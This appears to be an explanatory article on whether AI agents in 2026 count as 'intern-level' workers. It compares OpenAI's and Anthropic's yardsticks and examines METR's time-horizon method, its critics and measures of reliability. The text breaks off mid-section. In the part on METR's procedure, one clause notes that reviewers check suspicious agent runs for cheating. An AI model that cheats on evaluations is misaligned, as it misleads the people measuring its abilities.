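# Are AI systems in 2026 intern-level workers? The benchmarks and task studies behind the claim

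## What "intern-level" has been taken to mean

AI companies often compare their systems to kinds of workers. OpenAI speaks of a "research intern", Anthropic has used an entry-level researcher as a yardstick, and reports on tests comparing AI with professionals often use "expert-level". The intern comparison drew wide attention on 6 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

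The evidence for such comparisons comes from timed tests, graded samples of office work, company records, staff surveys and experiments with people who use AI in their jobs. Much of it does not cover what happens after the system submits its output. An employer also has to consider the work people do to set the task and to check and correct the result.

### Agents and how people test them

Suppose a school secretary has forty receipts from a class trip and needs a spreadsheet of what the school owes each teacher. A language model alone can only produce text in reply to text. With access to the scanned receipts and a spreadsheet program, and with software that feeds the result of each step back into it, the model can open each receipt, enter the sums, find that a column does not add up and go back to correct the error. A model that works through a task in many steps like this is called an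 agent. The software that supplies its tools, memory and working loop is called its scaffold, or harness. Any result reflects both the model and the scaffold, since the same model may fail at this task with one scaffold and succeed with another.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Here a tester might collect a hundred shoeboxes, work out the correct spreadsheet for each, and count how many the agent gets right. That count is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which the tester gets by having bookkeepers do the same shoeboxes and recording their hours and mistakes. If a bookkeeper needs ninety minutes, testers call it a ninety-minute task, even if the agent finishes in four minutes.

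Many benchmarks consist of one-shot tasks. The agent receives complete instructions and returns a spreadsheet to be marked, with no chance to ask questions or revise. But in the secretary's case, one receipt is illegible and another may be for a teacher's private lunch. An assistant in the office would ask about them, and would already know the answer the following year. And if the secretary has to recheck all forty receipts to be sure of the total, even a correct spreadsheet saves her very little work.

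### From a target to an announcement

OpenAI set its target in an October 2025 livestream with Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. A reporter for The Information, a technology news site, attributed the dated prediction to Pachocki and omitted Altman's hedge, describing it as something OpenAI "expects". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki said the intern was meant to speed up human research significantly and the 2028 system was meant to run research projects independently.

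Altman offered the 2028 goal partly to avoid the argument over AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a term for AI of broadly human ability whose exact meaning is disputed. He wanted to build a true automated researcher "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. A job title is also vague, though it sounds easier to check. *OpenAI roadmap revealed* had to guess what an AI research intern would be, and suggested ChatGPT with some added functions. Pachocki said that the planned system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He may only have been clarifying the phrase "AI researcher", which normally means a person.

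In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told a reporter for The Information that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern. The reporter, who was covering a machine-learning conference in Seoul, paraphrased the remark. The headline, which called the model "Better at AI Research Than Most Human Interns", made a different claim by applying "most" to interns rather than tasks. A researcher with a small job may well choose the model because it starts at once and needs no meeting, even where a good intern would do the job better. Brown's preference also doesn't cover the remaining tasks, which may be the reason for having an intern.

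The announcement of 6 September included the qualification "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The complaint is fair, but it concerns the measurements more than the definition, which anyone can read and apply. By 29 September, Altman had dropped the qualification in his keynote speech to developers, as *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports. The title repeats his words, which call the system an intern rather than an assistant at an intern's level, the description used a year earlier.

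OpenAI has since compared its models with a more senior worker. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) reports that nearly all the researchers OpenAI polled for a follow-up report of 18 November would rather work with its newest internal model than with the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Like Brown's remark, this is a preference between two kinds of help, and it does not establish that the model can do an engineer's job.

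### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", and the tasks have to include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A task is well-defined when someone has already decided what the question is and what would count as an answer, as in "Train this model at five learning rates and report which gives the lowest error." "Find out why the new model is worse at arithmetic" is not well-defined, because the researcher must first work out where to look, and a bad first guess can waste a week. Breaking that request into well-defined tasks is itself research, and under OpenAI's definition a person may have to do all of that work.

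The definition doesn't limit how much direction a person can give. The person might write a brief on Monday and read the results on Thursday, or might make a correction every twenty minutes and so do a fair part of the work. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks, and that people still set the aims of the research, choose which ideas and findings to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, stop or release a system. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, accordingly describes the intern as "a parallel execution layer around human researchers". By contrast, the researcher planned for 2028 would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, as Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

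The "few days" are how long a skilled researcher would take. A student new to the company's code might need two or three weeks for the same task, so in this respect the definition is more demanding than the word "intern" suggests. But only some of the tasks have to be this long. The word "including" doesn't specify what share, and "can" doesn't specify a success rate. Taken literally, the definition would fit a system that occasionally completed a three-day task. OpenAI presumably means something stronger, but how much stronger depends on its measurements.

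Pachocki's 2025 target was an intern that would accelerate research, whereas a system meets the 2026 definition by carrying out tasks. Acceleration needs separate evidence, because an agent may complete tasks whose results nobody was waiting for, or whose results take as long to check as the work would have taken to do. OpenAI writes that its findings fit a common impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but it cautions that overall progress will probably not keep pace with its figures on agent use.

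### An entry-level researcher and an expert

Anthropic used a junior worker as its yardstick for a different purpose, to decide when its models needed stronger safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a version of a public commitment, first released in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy required these safeguards once a model reached certain capability thresholds, one of which was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The threshold could also be met by a dramatic acceleration in the rate of "effective scaling", roughly the pace at which added computation and better methods make models more capable. Anthropic later split the two conditions into separate levels.

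This wording is far stricter than OpenAI's. "The work" means the whole job, and "fully automate" means that no human is left to do the parts that are hard to automate. Only "remote-only" makes the standard easier to meet, since it excludes anything an employee has to do in person.

One system can therefore meet OpenAI's definition and fail Anthropic's. Suppose an agent, given a clear brief, can adapt a published training method to new data, a task that would take a skilled researcher three days, and succeeds four times in five. It is a research intern in OpenAI's sense, even though a supervisor writes the briefs, spots the failures and chooses what to try next. An entry-level researcher at the same company does more over a few months. She hears a colleague mention that the scores on some test look noisy and works out whether it matters, drops an experiment after two days because an early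 result has made it pointless, and remembers in March why January's run crashed. If the agent can do none of this, someone else must, and the entry-level job still exists. The reverse is hardly possible, because an agent that did the whole job would also do its well-defined parts.

The two companies also had different incentives. For OpenAI, the research intern was a milestone, so reaching it was good news. For Anthropic, a model that crossed a threshold could bring new obligations. Because each company judged its own models, OpenAI might have been tempted to accept too little evidence for a positive finding, and Anthropic to demand too much. This is a reason to seek outside checks on both, though it is not evidence that either company judged wrongly.

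"Expert-level" usually means parity with professionals on single deliverables, which are finished pieces of work that a client or manager could receive, such as a legal memo, a budget or a slide deck. Graders compare the AI's version with a professional's and record how often they find it at least as good. The professional's experience counts only as far as it shows in that one piece of work. Whoever wrote the brief has already decided, for example, that the client needs a memo and what question it should answer. A system could therefore match experts at memos and still make a poor intern, if it could not cope with a vague request or a change of plan halfway through.

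### Six criteria for the comparison

An employer could compare an AI system with a human intern on six criteria. Task length is the time a skilled person would need for the work. Reliability is how consistently the worker succeeds, both across different tasks and across repeated attempts at the same one. An intern who has formatted one table correctly will usually format the next one correctly too, but an employer cannot assume the same of an agent. Supervision is the time other people spend on instructions, checks and corrections. These three depend on one another, since an agent might need hourly correction to complete three-day tasks but none for ten-minute tasks.

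Judgment about unclear goals is the ability to make sense of a request that its author has not thought through. An intern might make a sensible guess, ask for clarification, or tell a supervisor that the experiment she asked for will not answer her question. Human interns vary a great deal in this ability, and a careful supervisor gives a new one fairly well-defined work. OpenAI's restriction to such tasks is therefore a reasonably fair picture of an intern's first weeks, though it fits the last weeks of a good internship less well.

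Learning over weeks is perhaps the criterion where people have the clearest advantage. An OpenAI job posting for early-career researchers, who are full-time employees and not interns, offers a mentor and a first month of research bootcamp before they join a permanent team. The company presumably pays for that month because it expects better work later. A deployed model's parameters, the numbers set in training, normally stay fixed between releases, so an agent carries over from one week to the next only what its scaffold stores and feeds back to it. A new release may be better in general, but it does not come with knowledge of a particular team's code and habits.

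Finally, the cost of an intern includes a mentor's hours as well as pay, and the cost of an agent includes a reviewer's hours as well as computation. The computation is a significant expense, at least for heavy users. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of it a day at the prices outside customers pay.

The three yardsticks cover these criteria unevenly:

| Criterion | OpenAI's research intern | Anthropic's entry-level researcher | "Expert-level" on deliverables |
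|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | A few days, for some tasks | As long as the job's projects run | The length of one deliverable |
| Reliability | No success rate | By implication, about that of the employee | Quality across many deliverables, often with one attempt at each |
| Supervision needed | Permitted, without a limit | By implication, no more than a junior employee needs | Usually none during the task; later checking is outside the comparison |
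| Unclear goals | Outside the definition | By implication, as far as the job requires | Mostly outside, because the brief is complete |
| Learning over weeks | Not covered | By implication, as far as the job requires | Not covered |
| Cost | Not covered | Not covered | Not part of parity |

Most of Anthropic's column is inferred from the words "fully automate". The phrase includes no success rate or number of supervised hours, but a company could hardly do without its junior researchers if the system replacing them were less reliable or took up more of a manager's time. Cost can't be inferred in the same way, because a system could meet any of the three standards and still cost more than the person.

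## Timed task suites and the time horizon

OpenAI measures its intern's tasks by how long they would take a skilled researcher. The best-known figures on that scale come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

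### How METR measures a horizon

METR's suite for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as factual questions about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes two of the hardest. One takes about eight hours and requires a programmer to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics processors, without losing any of the tool's functions. The other takes about 30 hours and involves repairing the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that the robot follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

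Each task comes with full instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. It must also be a single piece of work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault and the next step depends on what the programmer has already tried.

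Next, METR hires professionals to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and times them as they work as fast as they can. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while an ordinary average would be two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

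METR then uses a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold for each model. It runs each model six independent times on every task in the main suite, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

The last step reduces these successes and failures to one number per model. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to success against the logarithm of task length:

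P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P(success) is the predicted chance that the model completes a task, t is the task length, h is the model's 50% time horizon in the same units, and b is positive and sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that best match the results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the predicted chance is one half.

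If a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 0.6, the formula predicts success on 77% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 65% at one-hour tasks, 35% at four-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks. On the same curve, the 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

An agent with a predicted 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew in advance which tasks fell into which group would find the agent far more useful than "50%" suggests, but the horizon doesn't provide that information.

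Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on this chart means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so they don't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

### From seconds to the edge of the suite

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. The first five rows below come from estimates METR released with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which a METR researcher wrote in March.

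| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 2.3 |
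| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The January figures for the newer models are somewhat too high. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. After enlarging its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of this speed-up came from the change in tasks. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, even though the models were the same. A model's horizon evidently depends on the tasks used to measure it, and another reasonable set would give a different number.

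The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to estimate where the curve crosses it, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours, the figure he remembered, to eight or 20. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

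METR responded with a harder suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports new evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

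Longer tasks let a suite measure longer time horizons, but it is harder to time people on them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to attempt one. A suite with tasks that take weeks is therefore likely to depend heavily on estimates of how long people would take.

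### Whose hours the chart counts

The people METR times, whom it calls baseliners, have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without prior context. METR therefore says that a two-hour task is best understood as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor, and that its task lengths probably overstate how long the same work takes someone who does it as part of a regular job. These times suit a comparison with interns fairly well, since an intern is also new to the code. But OpenAI's definition refers to a skilled researcher, who may know the code well.

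The most sustained criticism of these human times is Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. Witkin points out that METR recruited its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 tasks that METR took from HCAST, its main collection of software tasks, the original chart relied on 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin considers this sample far too small and too biased to represent software engineers in general.

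He also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour, which rewarded slow work. That would make tasks look longer than they are and inflate the horizons. However, his own account of the bonuses weakens the objection. An engineer on $100 an hour, doing a task that takes four hours on average, received a $200 bonus for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest. An extra hour earned $100 but put the $400 at risk, so a strong engineer had an incentive to hurry. The hourly rate could still have tempted someone with no hope of being fastest to work slowly.

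Sampling errors can distort the horizons on the chart without changing the doubling time. If METR's baseliners were all twice as slow as the professionals it had in mind, every task length and every horizon would be twice what it should be. On a logarithmic scale, all the points would sit one doubling too high, but the slope of the line through them, which determines the doubling time, would be the same.

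*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, supports this. It accounts for uncertainty that METR's method leaves out by treating each task length as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the baseliners as a group were faster or slower than intended by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 could then become about five hours or about 28.

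ErnestScribbler also found an error that works against Witkin's conclusion. METR averages only successful attempts, but an engineer who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours. Leaving such attempts out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Witkin is right that the absolute numbers are poorly supported, but not all of the errors overstate the models' abilities.

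How METR assigned its engineers could also bias the trend. If the strongest engineers got the hardest tasks, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short relative to the easy ones, and the chart would understate how fast horizons have grown. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The intern claim depends most on long tasks, but few of these have measured human times. Time Horizon 1.1 included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The other 26 had estimated lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the whole suite lacked usable human times. An error in one expert's estimate matters far more for a 20-hour task than for a 20-minute one, because fewer other results constrain the long end of the curve.

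### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises with the logarithm of task length, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 has the same effect on the predicted odds of success as one from 30 minutes to five hours. The logistic curve is not based on a theory of problem-solving. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems, calls the curve "a convenient functional form".

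Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between log task length and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others. Their simpler version is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·f(log₂ t))))

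Here a is a model's ability, and f is the spline, shared by all the models, that converts log task length into difficulty. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's, with a equal to b log₂ h. A second version also estimates a separate difficulty for each task from which models solved it.

To compare the versions, Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, hid one group at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Both splines predicted better than the straight line on all 12 scores. The gain came mostly from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from noise.

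The spline is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that half-hour tasks were generally barely harder for the models than two-minute ones. A tenfold rise in the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than the next tenfold rise, although the two look the same size on METR's chart. GPT-4's horizon was at the lower end of this flat stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, so part of the rise between them exaggerates how much the models improved.

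This correction hardly changes the horizons of the newest models. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line again, and for the strongest models the splines and the straight-line fit nearly coincide. The finding matters more as a warning about longer suites. Nguyen and Fithian could check the relationship only up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why it should stay linear beyond that. Difficulty might level off again, so that a jump in horizon from 40 hours to 200 would mean little, or it might rise so steeply that horizons would stall while the models kept improving. Their paper appeared in October 2026, the month before METR published its longer tasks. They recommend that anyone extending a suite plot task length against difficulty before interpreting the horizons.

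METR (2026) itself wrote in January that a spline would be better than its two-parameter curve. It kept the simpler curve partly because it wanted people to understand the method easily, which is a fair consideration for a chart with so many non-specialist readers.

Extending the trend into the future is a separate problem. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth models to the data. The models matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Evidence so far gives little support for expecting a slowdown. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, already above what the long-run trend implied. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

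### How tidy tasks favour models

Even a perfectly measured horizon would cover only the kind of work in the suite. Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones, as Witkin recounts. A program scores every result. No task involves working with or competing against other agents, few require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment also tends to stay the same unless the agent changes it, whereas a researcher at a company might find that a colleague has altered the training code she was testing the day before.

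Automatic marking favours models in two ways. First, a program can confirm that a function returns the right numbers, but it may take a person to notice that the code is unreadable or solves the wrong problem. In follow-up work, agents' performance fell substantially when METR judged their work as a whole. Second, developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check success. Models have therefore had much of their most effective practice on the tasks that are easiest to put in a timed suite, while human engineers have learned on messier ones.

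Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors to study the difference between tidy and messy work. Witkin reports that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks this result should have been the headline. It deserves more attention than it received, but it is out of date for current models because it covers systems released up to March 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour. The gap may well remain, but the 30% figure doesn't measure its size in 2026.

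Witkin also raises the problem of contamination, where models may have seen the answers in their training data. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original chart. Eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Some successes could therefore come from memory. Counting public tasks shows only that this risk exists, and estimating how many successes it explains would require comparing success rates on public and private tasks.

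METR agrees with much of this. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and have aims that no algorithm can score. It defends the trend by citing follow-up work that found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with different absolute horizons. In a reply to readers at Transformer, Witkin said the benchmarks in that work share the faults of METR's own: many rely on guesses of how long the tasks take people, the tasks are similarly artificial, and AI companies train their models to do well on them.

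His reply weakens the claim that the trends confirm one another, because measurements with the same flaw can agree and all be wrong. It doesn't show that the growth is an illusion, because models that once failed at ten-minute programming tasks now complete many that take people hours, and neither slow baseliners nor guessed times could produce that change on their own.

Outside software, task length may not be a good guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work. A horizon in hours makes little sense where longer tasks are not reliably harder. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

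### Reading "a few days" from the chart

Three eight-hour workdays total 24 hours, which is twice the central estimate for Opus 4.6 but well inside its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR did not trust measurements above 16 hours from the suite it was then using. Time Horizon 1.1 therefore can neither show nor rule out that any model had a horizon of a few days.

Some higher figures are extrapolations. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived it from an index of general capability that Anthropic keeps for its own models. The estimate assumes that the past relationship between such scores and METR's horizons still holds at task lengths where METR had almost no timed tasks. That may be true, but Nguyen and Fithian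 give good reason not to assume it.

A system can meet OpenAI's definition without having a time horizon of a few days, because it only has to be able to do some tasks of that length. A model with a 12-hour horizon would meet the definition fairly easily. With b again at 0.6, METR's formula gives that model a 35% chance of completing a 24-hour task, so it should complete quite a few tasks of that length.

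The 35% estimate falls if the 24 hours are measured for a researcher who already knows the project. Naam reports estimates that experts in a particular field work as much as ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers. A task that takes such an expert 24 hours might then take those programmers 240, and the same formula would give the model a 7% chance of completing it. That length is far beyond the original suite, so the 7% is only an illustration, but the drop from 35% shows how much the result depends on whose working time is used to measure the task.

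The chart does support a claim about somewhat shorter work. By early 2026, the best public model could succeed about half the time on well-specified software tasks that would take a capable newcomer many hours, quite possibly more than a working day. Success rates can be considerably lower for assignments of the same nominal length inside a company. In OpenAI's records for October 2026, the success rate was 35% on research tasks of four to eight hours.

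## How reliability is measured

Suppose two agents each clean 20 data files. The steady agent always cleans the same ten files correctly and always fails on the other ten. The erratic agent has an even chance of cleaning each file correctly. A tester who ran each agent once on each file would measure a success rate of about 50% for both.

The difference appears when a tester runs each agent three times on the same randomly chosen file. The steady agent has a 50% chance of succeeding all three times, because it either always succeeds on that file or never does. The erratic agent's chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

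The steady agent needs far less checking once an employer knows which files to give it. But the erratic agent is more useful if she can quickly recognise a good result, because it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, while rerunning the steady agent never helps.

### Succeeding every time

The usual measure of repeated success comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks:

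pass^k = average of pᵏ over all tasks

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a given task. When k is 1, pass^k is the ordinary success rate. An older measure used by programmers, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where an automatic test can pick out a successful attempt. A customer who asks for a refund gets only one attempt, so pass^k is more relevant there.

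Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of six, there are 20 ways to choose three of those runs, and four of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^3 for that task is therefore 20%. Cubing the observed success rate would give about 30%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

Real agents fall between the steady agent and the erratic one. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and 25% of the time on all eight, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). A perfectly steady agent would have stayed at 61%, while one with a 61% chance on every task would have fallen to 2%. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. On its hardest version, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded on 22% of tasks in one attempt and 9% in all three. An agent with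 a 22% chance on every task would have succeeded in all three attempts 1% of the time.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but METR's repeated runs cover newer ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of runs were unanimous: the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. About 60% would have been unanimous if the runs had been independent. Differences between tasks therefore explain much of what looks like luck in a success rate, and the kind of work partly predicts which tasks an agent will complete. In OpenAI's October records, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

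Requiring repeated success still shortens the tasks an agent can handle. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. Averaged over models, the ordinary 50% horizon was about 2.4 times as long. At that ratio, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a 50-minute task in all four attempts.

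### From 50% to 99%

An employer who needs a higher success rate can also give the agent shorter tasks. METR converts between success rates with a formula that follows from its logistic curve:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

h is the 50% horizon, and β measures the steepness of the curve. For an 80% success rate (p = 0.8), 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.84. The curve then gives horizons of about 71 minutes at 90% and about four minutes at 99%, and a 42% chance of success on a 24-hour task. These calculations are only illustrative, because METR distrusts measurements above 16 hours on that suite.

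Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week on METR's harder suite of November 2026. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and if success falls as steeply as it did for Mythos Preview as tasks get longer, Astra's horizon would be 7 hours 45 minutes at 80% and about ten minutes at 99%. It would have a 61% chance of finishing a 24-hour task. The steepness is a guess, since the new suite contains different tasks.

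Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, thinks reliability is the main problem with generative AI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he writes that a chart with a success threshold of only 50% does not address reliability "at all". He also points out that Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's suite only at the 50% level, so the same tasks could still measure progress at 80% or 95%.

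METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. In its original data the doubling times were 212 and 213 days. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but if the horizons all grow at the same rate, those at higher success rates will always lag the 50% horizon. With the steepness from the Mythos example, the 80% horizon is 2.4 doublings behind the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is nearly eight behind. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, those lags are about eight and a half months and 28 months. They may be longer on real work, since Naam argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

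Nobody has measured the 99% horizon directly. METR explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. If the marking program rejects correct answers on two tasks in a hundred, even a perfect agent scores 98%. Until someone builds a task suite that meets these requirements, any 99% figure depends on the shape of the curve.

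### A constant chance of failure

A simpler curve than METR's would follow from a simple account of why agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

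Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that this is because long tasks consist of many steps, failing one step ruins the whole task, and agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

Ord's model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model METR had measured, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

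People did not fit the constant-failure-rate model. The people METR timed succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant failure rate would imply 6.25% at 12 hours, but his own squaring rule gives 0.4%, so people beat the model by far more than he claimed. They may be better than agents at noticing and repairing an early mistake. Ord also suggested that the pattern might come from averaging over people of different ability.

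Later data counted against the model for agents too. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when things fail. It adds one number, s, to Ord's formula:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^s)

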